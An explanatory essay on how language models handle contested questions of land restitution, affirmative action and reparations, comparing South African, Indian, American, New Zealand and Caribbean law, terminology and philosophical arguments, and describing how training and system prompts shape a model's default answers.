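# How language models should handle disputes over land restitution, affirmative action and reparations in different countries

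## Historical redress and how the debate differs by country

Historical redress means measures to repair a past collective wrong, such as the seizure of a people's land, slavery, or the exclusion of a caste from schools and public office. Parliaments and courts have argued over such measures for generations, and many people now put the same questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users may ask about the law or the history, or they may ask for a verdict, and people disagree about how a model can answer that last request fairly. Some think it should give everyone the same even-handed answer. Others would fit the answer to the user's country or show the range of views people hold, and some critics reject neutrality as an aim. These proposals are hard to judge without knowing how much the law and vocabulary of redress vary between countries.

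Most disputes concern land restitution, affirmative action or reparations. Land restitution means returning land to the people or groups who lost it, or compensating them for it. South Africa has run a national programme since 1995, and GroundUp's *28 years later, thousands of land claims are still outstanding* reports that about 2.4 million people had benefited by the end of 2025. Official figures in SAnews' *Government’s Restitution Programme makes progress* show that about 3.9 million hectares had been restored at a cost of about R27 billion, and that claimants had received a further R27.6 billion in financial compensation. Claimants receive money more often than land. Daniels (2024), in *Tight budget derails land restitution*, reported a minister's count of 56,040 claims settled with compensation, compared with 8,314 claimants who got their land back.

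Affirmative action means preference or reserved places in education, jobs or office for members of disadvantaged groups. India's version, called reservation, dates from 1950, and Aygün and Turhan (2020) describe it in *Designing Direct Matching Mechanisms for India with Comprehensive Affirmative Action* as the most comprehensive such programme in the world. Reparations are payment, apology or other repair that a wrongdoer, or its successor, owes to victims or their descendants. For example, under the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, the United States apologized to the Japanese Americans it had interned during the Second World War and paid $20,000 to each survivor.

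### The law in five settings

Section 25 of South Africa's constitution both protects property and requires redress. The section, which is quoted in full at the start of the Government Gazette's *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2025), forbids arbitrary deprivation of property. Subsection (7) gives people who lost property through racially discriminatory laws or practices after 19 June 1913 a right to restitution or equitable redress, within limits set by an act of Parliament. The Natives Land Act, which confined African landholding to a small fraction of the country, dates from that day. The right to restitution does not cover what colonists took in the two and a half centuries before then, but subsection (5) separately obliges the state to widen access to land. *What South Africa's Constitutional Court ruling on the Tafelberg property means*, by Gumede, Hall and Subramany, explains how the court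 confirmed that duty in a dispute over a site in Cape Town.

Land claimants in South Africa had until the end of 1998 to file, and more than 63,000 claims arrived in time. Parliament reopened the window in 2014, but the Constitutional Court found the amending law invalid two years later. Officials may not process claims filed after the reopening until they have finished the earlier ones or Parliament legislates again, according to the land reform department's *Agriculture, Land Reform and Rural Development on resolution of land claims*. That could take a long time, because thousands of claims are outstanding and the government aims to settle 307 in 2026/27, according to GroundUp.

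The state may expropriate property in the public interest, which expressly includes land reform, subject to compensation that is "just and equitable". Section 25(3) lists five factors for deciding compensation, including market value and the history of how the owner acquired the property. In practice, courts start with market value and then ask whether that amount is just and equitable. The Supreme Court of Appeal (2026) confirmed this two-stage method in a case against the national roads agency.

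The African National Congress, then governing alone, tried to write nil compensation into the constitution itself. The National Assembly rejected that bill on 7 December 2021, as the legal study *Politics or Principle* records. Parliament later passed an ordinary statute, the Expropriation Act 13 of 2024. Under its section 12(3) it "may be just and equitable" to pay nothing for land taken in the public interest, and the section gives four examples:

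- land that the owner leaves unused, mainly in the hope that its price will rise;
- land that a state body acquired for nothing and does not need;
- land that the owner has abandoned;
- land worth no more than the state has already put into it by investment or subsidy.

The list is open-ended, but none of its four examples depends on whether a racial law once dispossessed somebody. Political summaries of the Act tend to leave this out. The closest provision is section 12(4), which covers land awarded to labour tenants, who have worked on a farm in return for the right to live there and use part of it.

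The Act is also not in force. The South African Government's *Expropriation Act 13 of 2024* page lists its commencement date as "To be proclaimed". Legal commentators cited in Moonstone's *SCA’s property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law* say that section 12(3) creates no automatic right to take land without payment, since courts would have the final say on the amount. Three challenges to the Act came before the Western Cape High Court on 3 August 2026. The Daily Friend, an outlet of one of the litigants, reported that the case was postponed at the end of that week to later in the year. No judgment had appeared in the press by early December. A model would therefore be wrong to tell users that South Africa now takes land without payment, and premature to tell them that the constitution plainly forbids it, because the judges have not decided that question.

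India's constitution provides for quotas, while South Africa's provides for the return of land. Articles 15 and 16 of India's constitution permit quotas in education and public employment, and articles 330 and 332 reserve seats in legislatures. *Making the Elite* (Shukla, 2022) traces the policy to demands that B. R. Ambedkar and other representatives of the "depressed classes" made in the self-governing bodies that followed the Government of India Act of 1919. Central quotas do not bind private employers. They now reserve 15% of places for the Scheduled Castes, whom other Hindus once treated as untouchable, 7.5% for the Scheduled Tribes, and 27% for the Other Backward Classes, a large and mixed set of lower castes.

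Those shares add up to 49.5%, just under the ceiling the Supreme Court set in *Indra Sawhney v. Union of India* (1992). The court upheld the 27% quota, excluded better-off members of the castes it covers, and held that reservation should not exceed 50% except in extraordinary situations. The ceiling limits guaranteed places, not the number of successful candidates from reserved groups. Aygün and Turhan explain that someone from a reserved group who wins an open seat on marks does not count against the group's quota. In 2019, the 103rd Amendment allowed up to 10% more for "economically weaker sections" outside the existing categories, a quota based on present poverty that does not require a past wrong. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment by three votes to two in *Janhit Abhiyan v. Union of India* (2022). The majority held that the 50% limit applied to the older quotas and did not bar the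 new one, so central reservation can now reach 59.5%.

American courts treat the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection as a limit on affirmative action. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful because their goals were too vague to measure, race counted against some applicants, and the programmes had no end point. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives. Decades earlier, the controlling opinion in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978) had rejected the argument that universities could use racial preferences as redress for general "societal discrimination", and universities afterwards defended them as a means to a diverse student body. In the same case the Court ruled out fixed racial quotas, whereas fixed quotas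 are the usual form of affirmative action in India.

Congress has never enacted reparations for slavery, so American programmes are local. In 2021, Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, approved $25,000 housing grants for Black residents who had lived there between 1919 and 1969 and for their direct descendants. The initial funding came from a tax on cannabis. In 2024, the conservative group Judicial Watch sued the city on behalf of people who did not meet the racial criterion, arguing that it violated their right to equal protection.

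New Zealand deals with Māori losses through negotiated settlements. The claims rest on the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. A 1975 act created the Waitangi Tribunal to inquire into breaches by the Crown. Since 1985 the tribunal has been able to investigate breaches going back to 1840, so New Zealand has no equivalent of South Africa's 1913 cutoff. Tribes negotiate with the Crown, and Parliament passes each settlement into law, usually with an account of the wrongs, an apology, some Crown-owned land and a sum of money. Waikato-Tainui in 1995 and Ngāi Tahu in 1998 each settled for NZ$170 million. A 1993 amendment bars the tribunal from recommending the return of private land, except for a narrow class of former state-enterprise land whose title carries a warning to buyers. Owners of that land would receive compensation if it were returned.

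Caribbean governments have pursued reparations more through international politics than through the courts. In 2014 the leaders of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a ten-point plan addressed to the European states that had run the slave trade and the plantation colonies. Its first demand is a full formal apology, and others cover public health, literacy, technology transfer and debt cancellation. No treaty or judgment has made these demands binding, and successive British governments have declined to pay. One legal obstacle is the principle that courts judge a state's acts by the law in force at the time of those acts. In 2025 Jamaica announced that it would ask King Charles to refer questions about the legality of enslavement to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, which is still Jamaica's final court of appeal. Caribbean governments also point out that Britain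 paid slave owners £20 million in compensation at abolition.

### Words that change meaning at the border

The word "reservation" means different things in different countries. An Indian who asks about it means a quota intended to remedy exclusion. To an American, it suggests land governed by a Native American tribe. Older South Africans may remember "job reservation", the apartheid policy of keeping certain kinds of work for whites.

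"Expropriation" is a technical term in South African law. The Government Gazette text defines it as compulsory acquisition for a public purpose or in the public interest, which covers taking a strip of land for a road as well as a farm for redistribution. The Democratic Alliance, a party that opposes the Act, talks of "land grabs", a phrase that appears in the headline of *'We will not accept a Bill that legalises land grabs'* (Mafisa, 2026). American lawyers call the same power eminent domain and New Zealanders call it compulsory acquisition, so in those countries "expropriation" is more likely to suggest revolutionary governments. The meaning of "compensation" is also in dispute. *Expropriation Act* (Nemakonde, 2026) reports the State Attorney's argument in August 2026 that the challengers should not use a dictionary to interpret the word in section 25.

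The word "claimant" has different meanings in two statutes, which is easy to miss. In the Expropriation Act, it means a person who has lodged a claim for compensation, typically the owner who is losing the land. In the older *Restitution of Land Rights Act, 1994* (LawLibrary, 1994), it means a person who has lodged a claim for restitution, typically someone whose family lost land to a racial law. A model that conflates the two statutes can attribute one side's rights to the other.

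"Reparations" in American debate nearly always means payments to Black Americans for slavery and segregation. Caribbean governments use the word for a programme of obligations between states, in which payments to individuals play little part. Many South Africans associate it with the one-off grants of R30,000 that the government paid to victims named by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the body that investigated abuses under apartheid. New Zealand's settlement statutes generally use the term "redress" instead.

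A word can be more contentious in one country than in another even when its meaning is similar, so no choice of vocabulary will sound neutral to readers everywhere. New Zealand histories use "settlers" fairly neutrally for nineteenth-century British immigrants, though some Māori writers use the term as a criticism. Calling a white South African a "settler" today can imply that the person does not belong in the country, and "one settler, one bullet" was a slogan there in the early 1990s. In the West Bank, the word refers to people who now live in Israeli settlements.

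### Disagreement inside each country

Replacing one global opinion with one opinion per country would be a mistake. South Africa's government is itself divided over the Expropriation Act. Hawker (2026) explains in *Unpacked* that the Democratic Alliance (DA), which sits in the governing coalition, is asking the court to strike the Act down. Dean Macpherson, the public works minister and a DA member, would have to carry out the Act. Judges asked why he had filed no papers setting out a legal position on it, according to SABC News' *Macpherson quizzed about failure to file papers in Expropriation case* (2026).

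The South African dispute does not divide neatly between owners and the dispossessed. AfriForum, which campaigns for Afrikaners, says in AfriForum Wêreldwyd's *AfriForum presents arguments against Expropriation Act in Cape High Court* (2026) that it wants sections 12(3) and 12(4) scrapped. The Institute of Race Relations, a classical liberal think tank whose legal arm is also suing, argues that land reform beneficiaries could themselves lose land without compensation, because the state subsidised its purchase. The Association for Rural Advancement, a land rights group, defends the Act because inflated costs slow reform, but concedes in the Legal Resources Centre's *AFRA Defends the Constitutionality of the Expropriation Act in Landmark Court Challenge* (2026) that nil compensation is not a complete solution. In the 2021 vote, the Democratic Alliance opposed the constitutional amendment because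 it went too far, while the Economic Freedom Fighters, a radical left party, opposed it because it did not go far enough.

In India, the groups that reservation is meant to help are themselves divided over it. Aygün and Turhan call the extension to the Other Backward Classes the most controversial part of the system, mostly because of its size, and note that some of the castes it covers have since gained land and influence. They also describe eligible candidates who decline to claim a reserved place, partly because of stigma. In a survey they cite from an elite engineering campus, 21% of students from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes found their fellow students hostile, compared with none in the general category. The survey covers only one campus, but it is consistent with the court cases, online forum posts and emails from scholars that Aygün and Turhan quote. When the Supreme Court ruled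 in 2024 that states may divide the Scheduled Caste quota among castes, some Dalit organisations welcomed the decision and others called a national strike against it.

Similar splits exist in the other three settings. In April 2025, New Zealand's Parliament voted 112 to 11 against a bill to redefine the principles of the Treaty, after tens of thousands of people had marched against it. The party behind the bill maintained that it stood for equal rights. In Evanston, Cicely Fleming, a Black council member who supported reparations, cast the only vote against the city's housing grants in 2021, objecting that a housing programme did not amount to reparations. In 2024, the government of Barbados planned to buy part of the Drax Hall plantation at market value from Richard Drax, a British politician whose ancestors had kept slaves there. Prime Minister Mia Mottley paused the purchase after Barbadians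 protested against paying the family anything.

### How a model comes to have a default response

A default response is what a model answers when neither the user nor the operator, the company that deploys it, has asked for a particular viewpoint. Developers mostly shape these responses through training instead of writing them in advance. They first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and other documents, which contains far more English than isiZulu, Māori or Marathi. The model learns the associations that a word like "reservation" most often has in those documents. Developers then train the model on judgements of quality. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same request, a second model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that score well. Some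 developers replace part of this human work with a model that grades answers against written principles. The people who compare answers or write the principles therefore influence what counts as a balanced reply about land or caste.

The operator can then add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. It may set the tone, ask for several perspectives on contested issues, or give the user's location, which the model otherwise has to infer from the language, spelling and details of the question. Changing the system prompt requires no retraining, so it can alter answers within minutes. In May 2025, an altered prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Training text, later training and the system prompt all influence an answer, so a slant in the answer is not enough to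 show where it came from.

### One question from three places

A sample question makes these differences concrete: "Should land taken under past racial laws be returned, even if present owners are not paid?"

A user who asks this question in Johannesburg will probably take it for granted that the laws are the Natives Land Act and apartheid statutes such as the Group Areas Act, and that some right to redress exists, since the constitution grants one in nearly the same words. The dispute is over payment. The user has heard politicians argue about "expropriation without compensation" for years and may assume, wrongly, that the 2024 Expropriation Act is already in operation or that it singles out land taken under racial laws. The question also combines restitution with expropriation without compensation, which South African law keeps separate. Restitution is an existing programme that the state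 has paid for, while no court has yet tested the power to set compensation at nil under the new Act.

The wording would sound slightly foreign to a user in New Zealand, where people are more likely to speak of Treaty breaches, or of *raupatu*, the confiscation of Māori land in the 1860s, than of racial laws. This user would normally assume that the Crown owes the redress and that a private family's house or farm is not at stake. The second half of the question therefore describes something that the settlement process almost entirely excludes. An answer based on the South African debate would confuse this user or cause needless alarm. Simply reciting settlement policy could also fail, since some people ask because they think it unjust to leave private land out.

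With no location given, the model has to guess. An Italian may read "racial laws" as the anti-Jewish laws of 1938. An American may think of land the government took from Native nations, and may assume that owners must be paid because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for private property the government takes. The phrasing resembles section 25(7) so closely that a model might answer about South Africa without telling the user it has chosen a country. It might also skip the law and go straight to the moral arguments for and against redress. That would suit a user with no particular country in mind, but someone in Johannesburg whose app had not passed on a location would not learn that the Act is not in force.

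## Which parts of a redress dispute turn on fact, law or moral principle

Anyone who answers the sample question, about returning land even if present owners are not paid, takes a position on what happened to the land, what a court would order today, and what people owe one another because of the past. A model can be right or wrong about much of the history and the law. Philosophers who agree about the facts have argued about the moral part for half a century, and much of what politicians and users say about redress is a shorter version of one of their arguments.

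### Taking the sample question apart

South Africa's national history is well documented, and a model can state it outright. The Natives Land Act and a further act of 1936 left Africans roughly 13% of the country's land. Later governments forced people out of cities and off farms, about 3.5 million of them between 1960 and 1983, according to the Surplus People Project, a research group. To establish what happened on a single farm, the model would need title deeds, survey records and the families' testimony. Without them, it can only tell the user where to look.

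The consequences of dispossession are harder to establish. Losing land made families poorer, but so did the bad schools, pass laws and economic change that came between a removal in 1960 and a grandchild's income today. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, calls this the causal problem, in which so many later events could have produced the same injury that nobody can confidently trace it to the original wrong. A model can report estimates and their assumptions, but not a definitive figure.

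The legal part of a redress dispute sometimes has a definite answer. For example, South Africa's constitution includes a right to redress, and a model can say so without hedging. But the law is still unsettled on whether a court would take a farm without compensating its owner, and a model should say that too.

The remaining disagreements are moral and concern whether the loss still gives anyone a claim, whether the claim is to the land itself or to something of equal worth, and who should bear the cost. The words about unpaid owners concern only who should bear the cost. Someone can consistently want the land returned and the state to pay the owner for it.

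Questions of fact, law and moral principle overlap. A judge who has to decide what is "just and equitable" makes a partly moral judgement, and a person who calls land "stolen" both describes an event and condemns it. A legal answer also leaves the moral question open, since someone can accept that a constitution protects the owner and still think the constitution is wrong. Separating the questions is still useful because it shows where evidence could change someone's mind. Two South Africans may agree that blameless buyers deserve payment but quarrel because one believes that most present owners bought their farms and the other believes that they inherited them. They could settle that quarrel by checking the deeds, but whether a blameless buyer should lose land would remain a moral question.

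### Theft, title and debt

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave past wrongs a central place in his libertarian theory of ownership, *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), though libertarians are often expected to side with present owners. In his theory, a person justly holds something if they acquired it fairly when nobody owned it, or received it through a fair transfer from someone entitled to it. Where people have broken those rules, his principle of rectification requires establishing what injustice occurred, estimating who would hold what without it, and moving present holdings towards that estimate.

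Because the information needed to rectify past injustice is usually missing, Nozick suggested a rough substitute. If victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would have been, and members of the poorest group are the most likely to descend from victims, a society might approximate rectification by making its worst-off group as well off as possible. He allowed that this rule might be implausible, but concluded that nobody could use his theory to condemn a scheme of transfer payments unless it was clear that no past injustice could justify it. A landowner who cites Nozick against redistribution therefore has to explain how the land became private property.

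Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, objects to basing rectification on an estimate of what would have happened without the injustice. Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson’s “Against Supercession”* (2011), a notice on an Indigenous law blog, summarises his argument that nobody can verify such an estimate, since the owners might have kept the land, sold it or gambled it away. Waldron also argues that a choice nobody made has no obvious authority over what people should hold now. Defenders of rectification can answer that courts already estimate the lost earnings of injured children who never chose a career. Some Indigenous nations also say they would never have sold, because their attachment to the land was not commercial. These replies work well for a modest estimate, such as the rent a family lost, but much less well for an estimate of how a whole century would have gone.

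Bernard Boxill argued in *The Morality of Reparation* (1972) that reparation is a debt, using three stories about a bicycle, retold in a summary from Oxford University Press. In the first, Dick steals Tom's bicycle and owes Tom the bicycle and an admission of error. In the second, Dick has given the bicycle to Harry, who doesn't know it was stolen. Harry is blameless but must still give it back. In the third, Tom has died and left the bicycle to Jim, so Harry must give it to Jim.

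Harry is in a similar position to a present landowner, except that he got the bicycle as a gift, while many farmers paid for their land. On Boxill's reasoning, a farmer who paid has a complaint against the seller, or against the state that guaranteed the title, but not against the dispossessed family. The argument therefore supports returning land without making the claimant pay, but not the stronger conclusion that nobody should compensate the farmer.

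Slavery left no stolen object to return. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations*, Boxill and J. Angelo Corlett instead treat the compensation that freed people never received as property that their descendants have inherited. Following John Locke, they argue that a wrongdoer's children are not paying for the crime when they give up the amount owed, because it was never part of their inheritance. Boxill and Corlett extend the debt from slaveholders to nearly the whole white population of the time, because most white citizens knew their government supported slavery and did not openly dissent. They acknowledge that abolitionists did dissent, and that people who did so in the Deep South could suffer for it.

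Critics object that a right to have an injury repaired is personal and ends with the victim's death, whereas title to an object passes to heirs. Yet executors collect unpaid wages on behalf of the dead, and it would be odd if a debtor could cancel a debt by forcibly withholding payment until the creditor died. This reply is stronger for stolen labour than for pain and humiliation, which many legal systems have traditionally treated as the victim's alone. Treating reparation as a debt also gives a rich descendant as good a claim as a poor one, which some supporters of reparations may not want.

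### What time does to a claim

George Sher argued in *Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights* (1981) that most claims to compensation for historical wrongs weaken over time. Compensation is supposed to give people what they would have had. If a family's farm had not been stolen, a granddaughter might have used the income to train as an engineer and build a company. She would have deserved the profits partly because of her own work, and since she never did that work, she cannot claim all of them. Each generation adds more choices of this kind, so the share of the missing wealth that derives from the theft alone shrinks, though the argument does not depend on a fixed number of years.

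Boxill and Corlett reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that inheritance is limited by the hardship or domination that honouring a claim would cause, not by the length of time between benefactor and heir. Such harm could arise after one generation or still be absent after ten. Jeff Spinner-Halev, in *From Historical to Enduring Injustice*, asks instead whether the injustice persists. He doubts that Chinese Americans have a claim to compensation for what their ancestors suffered, since they generally no longer suffer from it. Sher's argument also has little force against much of the South African programme, because some claimants themselves lost their homes under apartheid.

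Waldron's best-known argument, the supersession thesis, concerns changed circumstances rather than fading. It holds that a situation that was unjust when it arose can later become what justice requires. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) imagines several groups on a large plain, each with its own water hole. There is enough water for everyone, so each group may turn the others away. Then a drought dries up every hole in the east except group G's. G acquired its hole fairly, but it may no longer exclude its thirsty neighbours, group F. Rightful ownership therefore depends partly on circumstances.

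Waldron next changes the order of events. While water is still plentiful, F invades G's waterhole out of greed and forces G to share it, which is an injustice. Later the drought dries up F's own waterhole. F is now entitled to share G's, so its presence there is no longer unjust.

In the last version, F is stranded only because it invaded. If it had stayed at home, it could have survived the drought by moving to a hole in the west. G must still share with F, even if the invaders deserve no help, because their infant children have done nothing wrong and many would die on the journey west. Facts that wrongdoers created can thus change what justice requires.

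The thesis was originally about New Zealand. The Waitangi Tribunal found that the Crown had acted unconscionably when it bought 34 million acres, most of the South Island, from Ngāi Tahu for just over £14,750 and left the tribe 35,000 acres. Waldron does not defend the purchase, but he argues that the population is now about twenty times larger than in 1840 and that farming and cities have transformed the land. He therefore rejects reversion, his term for returning title to the original holders as if it had been theirs all along. He accepts apologies and at least symbolic compensation.

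Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron has shown only that supersession can happen, and doubts that colonisation in Australia meets the conditions for it. Boxill and Corlett argue that losing the right to get something back does not cancel the right to compensation for its loss, so even if F may now drink at G's waterhole, F still owes G for the water it took before the drought. Waldron later accepted most of this, agreeing in a reply to critics that supersession comes in degrees and does not cancel any compensation owed for the original wrong, including something like interest on the unpaid amount.

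The thesis that survives is narrower than its reputation, and it does not always help owners. Waldron bases it on present need and insists that the passage of time alone supersedes nothing. A household that depends on its plot therefore has a strong case for staying, while an investor holding idle farmland next to landless families has a weak one. A model misreports Waldron if it summarizes him as saying that past wrongs stop mattering simply because they are old.

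Interest can make an old claim much larger. Suppose a family lost property worth $100 in 1900. With compound interest, the claim after 126 years, in 2026, would be 100 × (1 + *r*)<sup>126</sup> dollars, where *r* is the yearly rate. That is about $1,200 at 2% and about $46,800 at 5%. Simple interest, which accrues only on the original $100, gives $730 at 5%, less than compound interest at 2%.

Economic history can show what bonds or farms earned over those years, but not which return the family should receive. American prices have risen by close to 3% a year since 1900, so heirs who received 2% would get less buying power than the family lost. One could justify 5% by assuming that the family would have reinvested every cent for 126 years, which few families do, or by holding that whoever took the property should not keep what it earned. The first justification is based on the victim's loss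 and the second on the wrongdoer's gain, and choosing between them is a moral decision. The number of heirs also matters, because if the original owner and each descendant had three children, there would be 81 heirs after four generations, with shares of about $580 at 5% or $15 at 2%. A model that answers only "$46,800" has made several moral choices for the user and presented the result as arithmetic. It should state the rate, the reason for it, and the result at another defensible rate.

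### Descendants who would not otherwise exist

A stranger objection comes from a puzzle that the British philosopher Derek Parfit developed, the non-identity problem. Whoever exists today exists because particular parents conceived a child at a particular moment. Slavery and colonisation changed so many lives that, without them, different people would have been born. Lambrecht sets out the resulting argument premise by premise, in essence as follows:

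1. People have a claim to redress for a wrong only if that wrong injured them.
2. An event cannot have injured people who would never have existed without it, provided that their lives are worth living.
3. Nobody now alive would have existed without the great historical injustices.
4. Therefore nobody now alive has a claim to redress for them.

Boxill and Sher both answer by pointing to later wrongs. In the encyclopedia's version, Tom and Beulah leave slavery, and the government doesn't compensate them or protect their rights. They then have a daughter, Eulah, and the government continues to wrong them after her conception, which keeps her poor and ignorant as well. Eulah can claim for those later wrongs because they injured her and played no part in bringing her into existence. Cohen, in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, finds this convincing but incomplete, and limits the claim to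 the gains in welfare that the wrongdoer unjustly denied the child. The reply also requires a new wrong in each generation, which has to be shown with historical evidence. In the United States, a century of legal segregation provides much of that evidence.

Others reject the premise that redress requires harm. Lambrecht argues that claims to redress should rest on having been wronged, whether or not the wrong caused injury. For example, a man who secretly sleeps in a stranger's bed while the owner is away wrongs the owner without doing any damage. This account does not settle how much anyone should receive. Herstein (2012) still relies on harm, but argues that people can suffer it as members of a historically wronged group.

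The objection applies less to land claims. An heir who asks for a grandparent's farm relies on title, so she does not have to show that the theft made her own life worse. The objection also does not apply to claimants who were alive when officials took the land.

### Why a later generation might pay

In *Taking Responsibility for the Past* (2002), the Australian philosopher Janna Thompson focused on the obligations of those who owe redress. Nations sign treaties and expect later generations to honour them. Thompson argued that people who expect this of their successors must honour their predecessors' commitments too, and make amends where their predecessors broke them. The argument fits the Treaty of Waitangi closely but fits slavery less easily, because there was no agreement for slaveholders to break.

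The usual objection to reparations is that the people who would pay are innocent. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader of the US Senate, opposed reparations in 2019 on the grounds that nobody now living was responsible for slavery, and others add that many Americans descend from immigrants who arrived after abolition. *Reparations What Does Benefiting Have to Do with It* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a common answer. When someone joins a group that is already in debt, part of their membership fee may go toward paying it off, and this is not unfair even though they did nothing to incur the debt. Taxpayers likewise repay government bonds issued before they were born.

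The comparison is imperfect, because most people never chose their state. It also has an awkward result in South Africa, where the democratic government repaid apartheid-era loans after 1994, so Black taxpayers helped settle the debts of the state that had oppressed them. If restitution comes from the same treasury, victims again bear part of the cost. Some people argue that present owners should therefore pay. Others reply that owners who bought in good faith should not have to pay alone what the whole country owes.

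In *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022), Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò tries to defend reparations without estimating what would have happened had the injustice not occurred, or asking whether today's claimants would then have been born. He argues that slavery and colonialism built a worldwide system that still channels advantages to some people and disadvantages to others, and that reparation means building a just system in its place. Climate change has a large role in his argument because he expects it to do the most harm to people whom the present system already disadvantages. He holds that the burden of reparation should fall on those who have the accumulated advantages, whether or not they are at fault.

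One objection to Táíwò's view is that it makes history irrelevant. If the goal is a fair distribution, one could defend the same transfers without mentioning slavery, and a wronged group that had since prospered would receive nothing. Táíwò can answer that history explains why disadvantage persists in the same places, and therefore which institutions need rebuilding and who should pay for it. That makes history useful as evidence, but it does not make the transfers repayment of a debt. A fairer distribution could also be achieved without anyone acknowledging the wrong. Bennett (2026), in *The Relevance of Apology to Reparations for Historical Injustice*, describes a view on which an apology is a necessary part of responding properly to one's own wrongdoing. People who hold that view would find even a generous development programme incomplete if nobody admitted the wrong it was meant to address.

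### Grounds for and against affirmative action

The same division applies to affirmative action. Course notes in Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* (2022) distinguish a forward-looking reason for reparations, that they would improve people's lives, from a backward-looking one, that people are owed them for past wrongs. The first reason favors people who are badly off now, while the second covers all descendants of the wronged, however wealthy.

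Backward-looking arguments justify reserved places as compensation for past wrongs. The standard objection is that reserved places burden and benefit the wrong people. Rejected applicants, many of them teenagers, bear the burden, while the gains go to those members of the wronged group who were already best placed to apply. Judith Jarvis Thomson replied in *Preferential Hiring* (1973) that applicants from a favoured group, though blameless, have usually benefited from the exclusion of others. This is plausible for the child of a professional family but much less so for a poor applicant from a high caste. India's courts addressed the complaint about who benefits by excluding better-off members of the Other Backward Classes from reserved places.

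Forward-looking defenders of affirmative action justify it by its results, such as doctors for neglected districts, officials who know the communities they serve, and less prejudice among people who study together. They need evidence that the policy works, but not proof of who wronged whom, and they have to accept that the policy may end or change its beneficiaries when the evidence changes. American universities adopted a defence of this type after *Bakke*, when they argued for diversity, and the case for India's quota for economically weaker sections is also forward-looking.

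Supporters of equal treatment without regard to group reject both grounds. They hold that rights belong to individuals, so a wrong done to someone else's grandparents does not justify denying an applicant a place because of race or caste. Justice John Marshall Harlan called the US Constitution color-blind when he condemned segregation in his 1896 dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, and many opponents of racial preference say they apply his rule consistently. They also argue that official categories prolong the divisions they are meant to heal, and that help based on income would reach disadvantaged people without sorting anyone by ancestry.

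Critics of income-based redress reply that income is a poor substitute for group membership where people of every income face discrimination because of their group. A means-tested grant will not help a Dalit engineer whom landlords turn away. How common such treatment is, and whether quotas reduce it, are empirical questions with different answers in different countries. Whether reducing discrimination can justify overriding an individual's claim to equal treatment is a moral question. A model that cites studies of campus diversity when an Indian user asks about ancestral wrongs is addressing a different argument.

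### Whether disagreement shows that no answer is correct

Opinion on redress varies so much between countries that some people conclude there is no correct answer, only local custom. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie made the classic version of this argument in *Ethics* (1977). He observed that people seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He concluded that differences in ways of life explain differences in moral codes better than differences in how clearly societies perceive moral truths.

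Disputes over redress support Mackie's argument from moral disagreement less than they first appear to. A New Zealander who would leave private farms alone and a South African who would expropriate them may share the principle that a state must repair what it wrongly took. Their laws differ, and so does the ownership of the land that could be used for redress. People also disagree within countries. If majority opinion made an answer correct, B. R. Ambedkar would have been wrong about untouchability for as long as most of the Hindus around him accepted it. These points do not defeat Mackie's argument, because some disputes persist when everyone accepts the same facts and the same law. The disagreement among Nozick, Boxill and Waldron, for example, is not mainly about history.

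A company writing a policy for its model does not have to decide whether there is a correct answer about unpaid owners. Even if there is one, the company has no agreed method for finding it. John Rawls explained in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that careful people may never agree even if there is a truth to find, because the evidence is complex and their different experiences lead them to weigh competing values differently. If there is no correct answer, the model can still get the 1913 cutoff wrong or leave out an interest rate. Either way, users need accurate history and law, and an account of which moral premises lead to which conclusions. A policy of providing these has moral commitments of its own, including respect for users' judgement. Whether a model should go further and state a conclusion is a separate dispute.

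The policy also does not require a model to treat every moral claim as open. Waldron describes himself as sceptical of the "grievance industry", yet his thesis starts from the premise that the original seizures were unjust. The philosophers disagree about what follows from such wrongs today, so a model would misdescribe their debate if it presented the justice of the Natives Land Act as evenly disputed.

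## The case for one even-handed answer everywhere

People who disagree about redress use the same few language models. A farmer near Johannesburg and the family claiming the farm may ask the same chatbot whether the land should go back, and neither had a say in how its developer trained it. Supporters of a single even-handed standard want the chatbot, by default, to give both users information that helps them judge for themselves, without steering either towards a verdict. They also want each user to be able to accept the response after seeing what the other received.

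Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) bases this standard on respect for users. Anthropic, which makes Claude, argues that a model fails to respect people's independence if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments. It therefore wants Claude to offer no unsolicited political opinions, stay accurate, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. When asked, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms their holders would recognise and support. Anthropic trains Claude by rewarding responses that fit written character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. It also includes the main rules in the Claude app's system prompt.

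Because of the condition about consensus, the standard calls for several views on whether an owner should lose land without compensation, but not on whether the Natives Land Act was just.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives a similar rule for ChatGPT, which should be objective by default with the user in control. Both companies apply the standard only to defaults. A user may ask for a one-sided essay, and Anthropic lets businesses configure its models to reflect the business's own values. Neither company's rule would prevent a land rights group in Cape Town from running a chatbot that argues for restitution.

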